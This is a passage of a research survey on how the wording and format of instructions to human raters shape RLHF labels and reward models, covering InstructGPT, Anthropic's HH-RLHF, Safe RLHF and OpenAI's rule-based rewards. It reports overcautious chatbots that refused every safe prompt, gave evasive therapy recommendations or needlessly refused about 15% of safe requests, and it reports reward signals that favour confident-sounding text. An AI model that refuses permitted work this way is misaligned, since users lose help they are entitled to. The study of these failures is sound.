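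A reminder about safety may likewise make raters suspect that the car is dangerous. If they then choose more cautious clips, the developer can't assume that the reminder changed only their values. In the food experiment, participants knew what they were choosing between, so a similar suspicion was less likely to affect the result.

### Truthful calibration and manipulation

Dandekar and colleagues recommend that developers tell raters about known limitations, such as a car's unusually wide turning circle, or regularly show them how the current version behaves. Because such information can change labels, a developer could also use it to get the labels it wants. The researchers distinguish truthful calibration from manipulation by whether the demonstrations represent the agent's actual behaviour. Developers can calibrate raters truthfully by showing them unfiltered examples, including failures.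 Selecting examples that give a misleading picture, for instance by hiding the failures, undermines raters' autonomy and makes the learned reward less reliable.

By this standard, a developer could not use the study's two videos unchanged. Each showed one kind of driving, chosen to raise or lower people's confidence. That was suitable for an experiment but would mislead raters about a real car. The standard could also apply to text. "The car completed this route without a crash" might be true of one trip and still mislead raters if the car had crashed on the previous nine.

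Unfiltered clips can also give raters the wrong belief for training, because they show how the agent drives now. In the theory, raters should judge an action by how the agent will drive after training. If an early version crashes often, raters who see this may reject manoeuvres that the trained agent could handle easily. Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing new clips as the agent improves, to keep raters' beliefs up to date. The older labels would still reflect what raters believed about earlier versions, so a developer would need to record which version each rater had seen.

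## Experiments with labels for text

Experiments on text have used more people than the driving-game experiments, and several also examined models trained on the labels. Few changed only the wording of an instruction. Some changed the format (the screen layout, question order or available answers), and others changed both wording and format. The three experiments on tweets and forum comments also had people judge one item at a time instead of choosing between two.

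### The same definitions on different screens

*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest experiment on format. In it, 917 people in the United States labeled tweets as containing hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone read the same tutorial, with the same definitions and examples. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts and collected three labels for each of 3,000 tweets under every layout. The table shows how often people applied each category.

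| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both categories on one screen, tick any that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| For each tweet, hate speech first, then offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| For each tweet, offensive language first, then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

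People used each category least when both appeared on one screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common layout in practice. They may have ticked the first category that fitted and moved on, or drawn a sharper line between the two because they saw them side by side. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because hate speech always came first on that screen. When people went through all the tweets twice, once for each category, they found fewer cases of whichever category came second, perhaps because they were tired.

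The smallest differences should be read with some caution. When both questions followed each tweet, asking about hate speech second lowered the share of hate speech labels by 1.4 points. The researchers report this as clearly significant (p < 0.01), but a simple calculation puts it at only about two standard errors, even if every label is treated as independent. In an earlier experiment they cite, the same change of order lowered the share by 7.3 points, so the size of the effect is not stable.

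Kern and colleagues then trained a separate copy of BERT, an early language model, on the labels from each layout. They tested the copies on new tweets with labels from all five layouts. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. The one-screen labels produced the worst model of offensive language. Its predictions agreed with those of the other four models at 0.68 to 0.75, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. The other four models' predictions agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90.

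The models did no better on labels from their own layout than on labels from the others, which suggests that they had not simply learned five different standards. Still, two developers who give raters identical definitions could get noticeably different classifiers because they arranged the screen differently.

### Asking whether something is there or whether it breaks a rule

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) asked two groups of people different questions about the same items. They wrote simple codes for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as a high sugar content in meals. One group said whether each feature was present, without seeing the code. The other group read the code, said whether the item broke it, and ticked the features that justified their answer.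 Each of the four collections contained 2,000 items, and 20 people from each group labelled every item.

Any one of the three features was enough to break the rule, so the researchers converted the first group's answers into verdicts by counting a yes to any feature as a violation. The converted answers produced more violations than the other method in all four collections, although the two methods should logically find equally many. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and less than 8 for clothing and comments.

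The effect on individual items was weakest for text. The researchers found a significant difference for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments, and a test at their threshold can flag up to 5% of items by chance. The evidence for an effect on comments therefore comes from the average across all of them.

People who read the rule also learned what the judgment was for, which might have explained the gap. To check, the researchers gave a third group the questions about features along with some context. For comments, they said the aim was to identify "respectful" ones. The gap between questions about features and questions about the rule remained, and for comments the share of items with a significant difference rose to about 10%. Asking whether an item complied with the rule, instead of whether it violated the rule, made no significant difference.

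Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer could harm someone. Suppose a rater thinks there is a probability p that a comment is obscene. If she wants to keep the expected cost of mistakes low, she should say yes when

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}} + c_{\text{missed}}}$$

A rater who judges whether a comment breaks a rule can make two errors, a false accusation or a missed violation. If she considers them equally bad, she says yes when she is more than 50% sure. If a false accusation seems twice as bad, she says yes only when she is more than 67% sure. A rater who is 60% sure that a comment contains obscene language could therefore say that it does, but also that it doesn't break the rule against obscene language. If a developer treats her first answer as a verdict, that verdict is harsher than the one she would have given.

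The converted labels may be harsher partly because any one of three features counts as a violation. If people wrongly said yes to each feature 5% of the time, the converted labels would report a violation for about 14% of harmless items (1 − 0.95³), while a single question about the rule allows only one error. This can't be the whole explanation, because 11 of the 12 individual features also got more yes answers from people who had not seen the rule. But that comparison is not quite even, since someone who has just said that a comment breaks no rule has little reason to tick a feature.

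The researchers trained models on each kind of label and tested them on new items that people had directly judged for rule violations. The models trained on converted answers were less accurate and raised more false alarms. Their training labels contained more violations, and nothing in the data indicated that people had meant to describe the items, not condemn them. For comments, switching to direct judgments improved a small language model's accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model and keeping the converted labels improved it by only 2.1%. However, results for comments varied a lot between training runs, and some comparisons were not significant.

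The test favours models trained on direct judgments, because direct judgments also supplied the correct answers. It is the right test for a developer who wants to predict people's verdicts, but it doesn't show that the more lenient verdicts are better.

### Personal judgments and detailed rules

The rules in that experiment were short. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of long ones in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They picked tweets on which earlier raters had disagreed.

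| Question | Other guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Give your own opinion and ignore what others might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed criteria, and a request to set personal feelings aside | 93.7% | 0.78 |

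Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_{\text{observed}} - P_{\text{chance}}}{1 - P_{\text{chance}}}$$

Agreement was 73.9%, but the kappa of 0.20 implies that people who used the two labels as often as this group did would agree about 67% of the time by chance.

Agreement was almost the same whether raters were asked about their personal feelings or about criteria given in a short definition. Detailed criteria increased agreement substantially, though the request to set feelings aside, which the short-definition group did not get, may also have contributed. Röttger and colleagues did not train a model on the labels, so the experiment shows only how the instructions affected agreement.

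High agreement shows that raters applied the same standard, but the standard may be a bad one. If a rule defined hate speech as any post containing a word from a certain list, raters could apply it almost perfectly. But they would label a post that quotes a slur to criticise it as hate speech, and they would miss a politely worded call to deport a minority. Kern and colleagues used a tutorial that warned raters about the first kind of mistake, with the example of an anti-racist tweet that contained a hateful term.

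Low agreement isn't necessarily a failure either, since a researcher may want to know how opinions about hate speech vary. Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset creators should decide whether to collect different beliefs or apply one belief consistently, because labels collected without that decision serve neither purpose well. They add that one advantage of detailed rules is that outsiders can read them and object.

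Balagopalan and colleagues think that both of Röttger's questions ask people to describe a post, and that neither asks them to judge whether it violates a platform's policy. If so, raters could follow detailed criteria with near-perfect agreement and still be harsher than the same people would be if asked for that judgment.

Developers face the same choice when they ask raters to compare chatbot answers. They can ask "Which answer do you prefer?" to get raters' personal opinions, or they can give raters a long set of guidelines for applying the developer's view. If they do both, they can't easily tell which view a label reflects.

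### Helpfulness and safety, together or apart

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University compared asking one overall question about chatbot answers with asking two separate ones. In their proposed method, crowdworkers rank each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For comparison, the team collected a single overall preference for each pair of answers from its first round of training.

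Raters agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but 61.7% on the overall question. When the researchers checked a tenth of the work, they approved at least 90% of the separate labels and less than 80% of the overall ones. They give no margins of error for these figures.

Dai and colleagues say that asking about helpfulness and safety separately keeps crowdworkers from being confused by the tension between them. But raters could disagree on the overall question without being confused. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer. Answer A refuses, and answer B is complete and well organised. Two raters may agree that B is more helpful and that A is safer, yet choose differently overall because one of them cares more about safety. In the weighted sum from the formal account, they would see the same features but weight them differently.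 Separate questions increase agreement partly because raters don't have to apply those weights.

Someone still has to choose the weights, and in Safe RLHF the developer does so during training. The team trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, which they call the cost. If J stands for the average score of the policy's answers, training maximises

$$J_{\text{helpful}} - \lambda \, J_{\text{cost}}$$

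The multiplier λ sets how much helpfulness the system gives up to avoid one unit of cost. It rises when the average cost is above the developer's chosen limit and falls when the average is below it. When raters are asked which response is better overall, each rater in effect chooses her own λ, which nobody records.

The team also trained a chatbot on the overall preferences with the usual method. It became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the question, because the training method changed too. Another result suggests that the method itself mattered. Dai and colleagues kept the separate labels but fixed the weight on cost in advance, trying seven values. The two middle values did worse than Safe RLHF, and the other five improved one goal at the expense of the other. GPT-4, rather than human raters, judged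 all these chatbots.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also reports better results from separate labels than from overall ones, again with a different training method for each. The advantage may be real, but neither comparison shows how much of it comes from asking raters two questions instead of one.

It can take forceful wording to get raters to judge helpfulness separately from harm. The guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version of the method for systems that handle images as well as text, tell raters to ignore safety and moral responsibility when they score helpfulness from 0 to 3. A bare refusal gets 0, and a detailed, well-structured answer should get a fairly high score even if it raises ethical concerns. These scores make sense alongside a separate score for harm, but a developer who used them alone to measure overall quality would reward detailed help with almost any request, including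 harmful ones.

### Scores and choices

Developers also have to decide whether raters should score answers or choose between them. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) asked two groups of raters to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, along with their own judgment, and varied only how they gave their ratings. Thirteen workers scored single chatbot answers from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw two answers at once and picked the better one or "equal". The researchers then converted the scores into preferences, so that an answer with a 5 beat an answer with a 4, and compared the two methods on 500 pairs.

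| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both methods gave the same verdict | 40.6% |
| One method favoured an answer, the other rated them equal | 45.0% |
| The methods favoured opposite answers | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues emphasise that scores and choices disagreed for about 60% of pairs, but in most of these cases one method gave a tie. When both methods gave a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time.

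Some of this is ordinary disagreement, since different people gave the scores and the choices. Even within the group that made choices, a worker matched the verdict of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when just one side said "equal". In a further test, people scored both answers side by side, and their scores conflicted with the original scores for 58% of pairs, about as often as scores conflicted with choices. Seeing two answers together may change how people judge them, or the labels may be noisy.

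But differences between people can't explain all of the conflict. The language model GPT-3.5 both scored and chose between answers in a much larger set of pairs, and its scores also conflicted with its choices in 58% of cases. The researchers think that raters look for different qualities under the two formats, but their evidence is mixed. They write in their summary that people give denser answers higher scores, but in one of their detailed examples, people chose the denser answer in a direct comparison and took points off it when they scored it alone.

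The human dataset was too small for training, so Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on GPT-3.5's labels instead. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from a small chatbot, and people compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. When people chose between answers, the small chatbot won 33.9% of comparisons without a reward model, 39.2% with one trained on scores and 45.1% with one trained on choices. When people scored the answers instead, training on scores raised the win rate by 5.0 points, slightly more than the 4.3 points from training on choices.

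A difference of 0.7 points is tiny, so it is safer to conclude that a clear lead disappeared when the form of the test changed. This matters to developers who use human judgments to decide which of two systems to release. But GPT-3.5 wrote the training labels, so the experiment can't show how the format of human labels affects a trained system.

### Overall quality and particular errors

An overall score also doesn't show what raters paid attention to. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of raters to score 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The texts included summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. A second group answered yes-or-no questions about ten kinds of error in the same texts. The researchers then fitted a weighted sum of the errors to predict the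 overall score.

Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the material in the request lowered it much less. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no effect, but each occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, so the experiment can't show how much raters care about harm.

A reward model trained on these overall scores would penalise a refusal more than a false statement. This may be because refusals are easier to notice than factual errors, which take work to check, rather than because raters care less about truth. When several people looked for the same errors, their agreement was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale that corrects for chance.

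Asking directly about factual errors solves only part of the problem. As an attention check, the researchers included texts written in response to a different request. Raters reported more factual errors in these texts, even though the instructions told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Their low opinion of the whole text apparently influenced their answers to the narrower question.

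In a second experiment, the researchers kept the questions the same and changed the texts. They prompted the language models to sound either authoritative or uncertain, and did not show the crowdworkers these prompts. The researchers also checked 300 of the texts themselves to estimate the true number of errors, though they acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive texts. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in the uncertain texts than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

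The tone of the text influenced raters' answers even to "Is the response factually incorrect?", which is about as clear as a question can be. The instructions stayed the same, so this is not a wording effect, but it limits what better wording can achieve. Hosking and colleagues expect precise instructions, more examples and trained raters to help somewhat, although they did not test this.

Overall scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), so training on them could teach a chatbot to sound confident. Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. The researchers call this preliminary evidence, because the models differed in other ways too.

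### Added context and the missing test of a safety emphasis

In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, people compared the same pairs of answers with and without a label marking the advertising. Everything else about the task stayed the same, so the design can measure how the label affects preferences. The researchers also repeatedly split the judgments in half at random and estimated preferences from each half. The halves matched closely, with a reliability of 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it. Preferences can therefore be very stable whether or not people know they are reading an advertisement, so a developer can't use stability to decide whether raters had the context they needed.

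In the delivery game, the wording of a question could have affected which people the researchers excluded, and exclusions can change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters from preference data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no large randomised test of how emphasising safety in the instructions affects raters' comparisons of chatbot answers. In the studies closest in subject, raters judge safety in a separate question, so the results can't show how much a reminder about safety changes an overall preference.

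The related experiments also support different predictions. In the food study, telling people to consider health made them stricter about unhealthy food. In the experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues, people shown a rule were more lenient than people asked about the features it banned. A line about safety could make raters penalise risky answers more heavily, or make them more reluctant to call a borderline answer unsafe. The second effect may be weaker for chatbots, since a rater who wrongly calls a chatbot's answer unsafe isn't accusing a person of anything.

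## What developers have told their raters

Few developers publish what they tell their raters, but some research papers reproduce the instructions or describe problems they caused. These papers are good evidence of what developers asked for. They rarely show what another wording would have produced, because the developers wanted a working system and had little reason to compare two versions of an instruction. The most detailed accounts date from 2022 and describe systems that are long out of date.

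### InstructGPT: different priorities for training and testing

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3, to do what users asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. The reward model learned from pairs of ranked answers, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

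While collecting these training labels, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations it reversed the order, because truthfulness and harmlessness were what the researchers "really care about". They didn't put harmlessness first in training because that would have meant teaching the system to refuse some requests. The right amount of caution varies between applications, and a system that learns to refuse may also turn down innocent requests. The researchers left the problem of refusals for later.

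The evaluation instruction defined "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", with examples, and ranked being truthful and harmless above being helpful for most tasks. But if one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical advice, legal advice or loan applications, raters were to favour the more helpful answer. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

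Suppose a user asks how to treat a burn. Answer A gives full directions but includes one doubtful claim, while answer B is short, accurate and sends the user to a doctor. With invented numbers, A scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for truth and safety, and B scores 1 and 3. If raters in training give helpfulness twice the weight of truth and safety, A leads by 7 points to 5 and they choose it 88% of the time. If evaluators instead give truth and safety twice the weight of helpfulness, they choose A 12% of the time. The exception would not change the evaluators' result, because the question is medical.

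A policy trained on the first set of labels will produce more answers like A. Its training reward will rise and its evaluation score will fall, even if the reward model predicts the training labels perfectly. The change of question between training and evaluation causes the whole gap in this example, but developers often take such a gap as a sign that the policy is exploiting flaws in the reward model. A developer could distinguish between these causes by asking some evaluators to judge the same answers under the training instruction.

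Despite the mismatch, evaluators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. GPT-3 more often failed to attempt the task at all, so InstructGPT would probably have won under either priority. The order of priorities should matter more when both systems being compared do what users ask.

The instruction to put helpfulness first may also have affected how InstructGPT handled harmful requests. Ouyang and colleagues write that the model's greatest limitation was perhaps that it usually followed the user's instruction even when this could lead to harm. When users told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. One would expect this from labels that put helpfulness first, but OpenAI did not train a second model on the opposite priority, so nobody can say how much the instruction contributed.

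The exception in the evaluation instruction has an odd consequence of its own. Consider three answers to a low-stakes request, again with invented scores:

| Answer | Truth and safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 1 |
| Y | 2 | 3 |
| Z | 1 | 5 |

Suppose a rater treats one point as "slightly" less safe and two points as "much" more helpful. She picks Y over X and Z over Y, because the less safe answer in each pair qualifies for the exception. But she picks X over Z, because Z is two points less safe. No set of scores can put Y above X, Z above Y and X above Z.

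This matters because evaluators compared every model with a single baseline. If the baseline answered like Y, a model that answered like Z would beat it and one that answered like X would lose to it, even though the same raters would choose X over Z in a direct comparison. Real raters may have set different thresholds, since OpenAI let them decide what "slightly" and "much" meant.

During the project, OpenAI also stopped asking raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because the question required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether an answer denigrated a protected group or was inappropriate for a customer assistant.

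Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward "epistemic humility", or admitting the limits of one's knowledge, and they suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged in some of its answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, for example, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved, such as the weight of the cannonball and what the pumpkin was made of. The researchers did not test their explanation by removing the instruction, and they wrote that the exact effect of different instructions needed more study.

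### Anthropic: picking the more harmful answer

Anthropic gave its raters more freedom when it collected the conversations in HH-RLHF. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) say they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and did not set out to define the words. They hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one checked more thoroughly.

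In a page of advanced instructions, Anthropic told raters on the helpfulness task to ask whether a response was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help. It told them to check suspicious facts and never to reward the AI for telling them something false. It also told them that the AI should politely refuse to help with anything highly inappropriate. A "helpfulness" label could therefore reflect honesty and some harmlessness, and a developer who knew only the dataset's name would miss this.

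The warnings about honesty did not fully work. Crowdworkers often preferred responses with web addresses that led nowhere, which Bai and colleagues call probably one of the simplest possible lies to debunk. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Possible causes are the brief guidance and some crowdworkers' choice of difficult topics, where it is harder to say which response is better.

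The harmlessness data came from a separate task, headed "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things". Crowdworkers wrote messages meant to provoke harmful responses, a practice known as red-teaming. At each turn they saw two responses and chose the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from there. In training, the researchers treated the other response as the better one.

In the Bradley-Terry model, switching the label this way gives the answer to the opposite question, because the chance that a rater picks A as more harmful is one minus the chance that she picks it as less harmful. For real raters, the two chances may not add up to one if, as Shafir proposed, people look for faults when rejecting and strengths when choosing.

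The larger problem was that the question determined what crowdworkers saw next. A conversation typically contained about four comparisons. Each time a crowdworker chose the worse response, the conversation became more harmful, so the later comparisons seldom included a skilful reply to a harmful request. A reward model could learn from the labels what to avoid, but little about what a good reply looks like.

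At an earlier stage of the project, the researchers noticed that many of their trained chatbots gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues think that training had pushed too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness. A chatbot can easily learn to get a very good harmlessness score by saying that it can't answer. They would have preferred a "hostage negotiator", their term for a chatbot that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it, but the data had few examples of this.

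The researchers recommended that others ask crowdworkers to choose the better response instead. But in early versions of the experiment that used this wording, crowdworkers had to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the least harmful response, and some got confused and recorded the wrong one. Both wordings had drawbacks, and the researchers concluded that they would need clearer instructions.

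Their explanation for the evasiveness is plausible, but they did not train one chatbot on each question and compare them. They partly fixed the problem without changing the question, by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. So the mix of prompts also contributed to the evasiveness, and the paper gives no way to separate its effect from the instruction's.

### Asking about one rule at a time

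The AI lab DeepMind divided the instruction about good behaviour into separate rules for Sparrow, the chatbot in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). Raters judged whether Sparrow followed these rules and also gave their general preferences between responses.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) explain in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that DeepMind trained a second reward model to take a rule as input and detect when Sparrow broke it. The project's data included more than 14,000 conversations that people had annotated.

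The reward model is therefore given the question each rater answered, which the standard three-part record leaves out. Raters may also answer separate questions more consistently, as Dai and colleagues later found when they split helpfulness from safety.

DeepMind had to combine Sparrow's scores for following rules with its scores for general preference. Mu and colleagues point out that Sparrow's designers did not fit a model to check that the combined reward ranked responses correctly. A reply that breaks a rule could therefore still score higher than one that follows the rules, if raters like it enough in other respects.

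### Two gaps in OpenAI's safety instructions

Mu and colleagues at OpenAI report two cases in which their instructions to raters were not specific enough. In one, some raters ranking responses to requests about self-harm favoured those that gave the phone number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries.

The instruction did not specify where the user might be, so these raters made their own assumption. A rater who pictures an American user has good reason to prefer a response with a phone number, because it offers concrete help.

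A reward model's scores would reflect that assumption. Suppose that 70% of raters choose the response with the number when two responses are otherwise equally good. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, including the number then adds about 0.85 points to a response's score. The policy can gain those points by adding the number to every reply about self-harm, including a reply to someone in Nairobi.

A single sentence about users in other countries might have prevented this. OpenAI wrote something similar in 2022, when it told InstructGPT's evaluators that "the president" doesn't necessarily mean the president of the United States. It is unclear whether the self-harm instruction included such a sentence, because the paper doesn't reproduce the instruction. The paper also doesn't report how many raters were involved or whether a trained chatbot went on to recommend the hotline. The case shows how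 a gap in an instruction can affect labels, but not how often this happens.

The second case had a much larger effect. OpenAI asked raters to generate four responses to each prompt and score them from 1 to 7. The raters knew the company's policies and had labelled similar prompts for several months. OpenAI told them to collect "diverse" responses, but did not say how many of the safe prompts should have an unnecessary refusal as one of the four responses.

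Only a third of the data for safe prompts contained such bad examples. The safety data as a whole had three times as many refusals with good scores as refusals with bad ones. The reward model ended up scoring an unnecessary refusal of a safe request almost as highly as a helpful answer. The first chatbot trained with it refused every safe prompt in the test set and got a perfect score for safety. The safety labels that caused this made up only 1% of the reward model's data.

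To repair the data, the researchers replaced one of the weaker responses to each safe prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50 they had written. A chatbot trained on the corrected data no longer refused everything. The researchers also had to explain to raters, with examples, what they meant by "diverse".

The instruction changed which responses raters judged rather than how they judged them, so this was not strictly a wording effect. Every score could have been correct, and a developer who checked only whether the scores agreed with the policy would have found nothing wrong.

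### Replacing raters with written rules

Developers had already begun to use language models for some of the judging. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic used human labels to train an assistant to be helpful but used feedback from an AI to train it to be harmless. The AI judged responses against written principles. Mu and colleagues cite "choose the response that is less harmful" as an example of how general these principles were. This instruction leaves the definition of "harmful" to the model, much as Anthropic left it to its crowdworkers.

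OpenAI wanted more control, so Mu and colleagues divided the desired behaviour into propositions, simple statements that are either true or false of a response. One proposition is that the response contains a short apology. Others are that it expresses an inability to comply, or that it uses judgmental language about the user's request. A language model, which they call the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition is true of a given response.

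Written rules then state which combinations are desirable for each type of request. If someone asks for malware, the chatbot should apologize briefly and refuse, without a lecture. If someone asks for self-harm instructions, it should decline with empathy and acknowledge the person's emotional state. It should comply with a request to help classify a harmful text.

The grader's estimates enter the reward through a weighted sum. For a prompt p and a response c,

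$$R_{\text{total}}(p, c) = R_{\text{help}}(p, c) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(p, c)$$

Here R_help is the score from an ordinary reward model, trained on human judgments of helpfulness alone. Each φ is a probability from the grader, and each w is the weight on it. The researchers chose the weights by taking pairs of responses that the rules ranked and minimising the average of

$$\text{loss} = \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\text{total}}(\text{better})\big)$$

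Suppose the ordinary reward model gives working malware 3 points and a polite refusal 1 point. Before the rules have any weight, the loss for this pair is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. The loss reaches zero once the rules shift the gap by three points, which puts the refusal one point ahead. After that, the pair no longer affects the weights. The language model wrote both responses, and their order comes from the written policy, not from a rater's comparison.

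The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand and used them to test the questions they put to the grader. When the grader misjudged a response, they reworded the question and tried again. A new wording immediately applied to all the data, whereas changing the instructions for human raters could mean discarding old labels or collecting new ones.

The wording of instructions therefore still matters, but a developer can test it far more cheaply on a grader than on people. The result also depends on which model is the grader. The largest model matched the researchers' labels 93.6% of the time on average, and the next largest 74.8%. Since the researchers both wrote the policy and supplied the labels, a high match shows that the grader applies the propositions as they do, not that users would approve of the policy.

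Balagopalan and colleagues got harsher verdicts when they assembled them from people's answers about separate features than when they asked people directly whether an item broke a rule. This finding is in some tension with OpenAI's method, which also assembles verdicts from separate features. The method is less prone to that error, because OpenAI's researchers chose the propositions to fit their policy and checked the finished chatbots with direct human judgments.

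### The trade-off between safety and refusal

The researchers compared three chatbots. They trained the first only to be helpful, the second with human safety labels as well (after the repair), and the third with the written rules. Members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which chatbot had written them. The researchers also used the grader's propositions to test the chatbots automatically on a different set of prompts.

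| Safety training | No disallowed content, human judges | Safe requests not refused, human judges | No disallowed content, automated | Safe requests not refused, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 87.0% | 97.8% |
| Human labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.0% | 84.4% |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |

The chatbot trained on human labels was the safest, but it refused about 15% of safe requests. The one trained on written rules was slightly less safe but avoided most of those refusals. The difference in safety was clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations with chatbots. According to the automated test, the chatbot without safety training produced disallowed content 31% of the time, the one trained on rules 4% and the one trained on human labels 0.2%.

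Mu and colleagues summarise the two goals with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two percentages. Based on the human judges' ratings, the chatbot trained with written rules scored 97.1, the one without any safety training 95.8 and the one trained on human labels 91.7. The F1 score gives almost the same weight to a percentage point of safety as to a percentage point of compliance. It ranks the chatbot without safety training above the one trained on human labels, which many developers would disagree with.

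In the human evaluation, 283 of 353 prompts were safe requests. With that mix, the rules lead to about 2.7 responses with disallowed content and 2.4 needless refusals per hundred prompts, while the human labels lead to no responses with disallowed content and 12.3 needless refusals. Switching to the rules therefore avoids about ten needless refusals but adds almost three unsafe responses. That is better only if an unsafe response is less than about 3.6 times as bad as a needless refusal. The rules would probably be better for a recipe app, but perhaps not for a chatbot that teenagers use when they are in distress.

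The comparison does not fairly test human judgment against written rules, because the two methods used different examples as well as different judges. The uneven supply of refusals had already shown how sensitive the human version was to its data. In further runs, changing only the ratio of unsafe to safe prompts in the reinforcement learning step also shifted the balance between safety and refusal.

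Written rules also suit some goals better than others. Checking whether a response contains an apology is easy, but breaking down what makes an essay good is much harder. The researchers suggest using rules for what developers can specify and human preferences for the rest. They also warn that having a model grade responses reduces human supervision and may magnify the model's biases.

### Guidelines since 2025

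Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, even though these companies had the strongest models. The HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, from NVIDIA, contains more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. NVIDIA published its guidelines with the data, so outsiders can see much of what it asked raters to do.

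Three to five people judged each pair of responses. They could call one response slightly better, better or much better than the other, or say that neither was valid, but they could not call two valid responses equal. They had to justify their choice in one or two sentences. They could search the internet to check facts but could not use a language model.

NVIDIA added instructions for some kinds of task. For programming, raters had to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed established style. For languages other than English, they had to penalise responses in the wrong language. A reward model trained on the programming labels should learn to favour well-commented code, which may suit a beginner better than an expert who wants a short script. The dataset can't show how raters would weigh safety against helpfulness, because NVIDIA removed potentially unsafe prompts and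 responses.

NVIDIA filtered the scores further before publishing them. It kept the three closest judgments of each pair and discarded the pair if even those were more than two points apart. Suppose three people score a pair 2, 2 and 1 in favour of one response, and two others score it −2 and −3 because they read the guidelines differently. The filter keeps the first three, and the final score is 2. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement among raters (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) and list this filtering among the reasons for it. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how uniformly raters understood the guidelines.

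Raters may also receive instructions that aren't in the published guidelines. Scores were most often near 2 in either direction for general questions, science and programming, but clustered around zero for other languages. Scale AI managed the raters for the first three groups, and another company, Translated, managed those for other languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI might have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments. The prompts in other languages may also have been easier, so that the responses differed less. If Scale AI's training explains the difference, it changed the labels without any change to NVIDIA's written guidelines.

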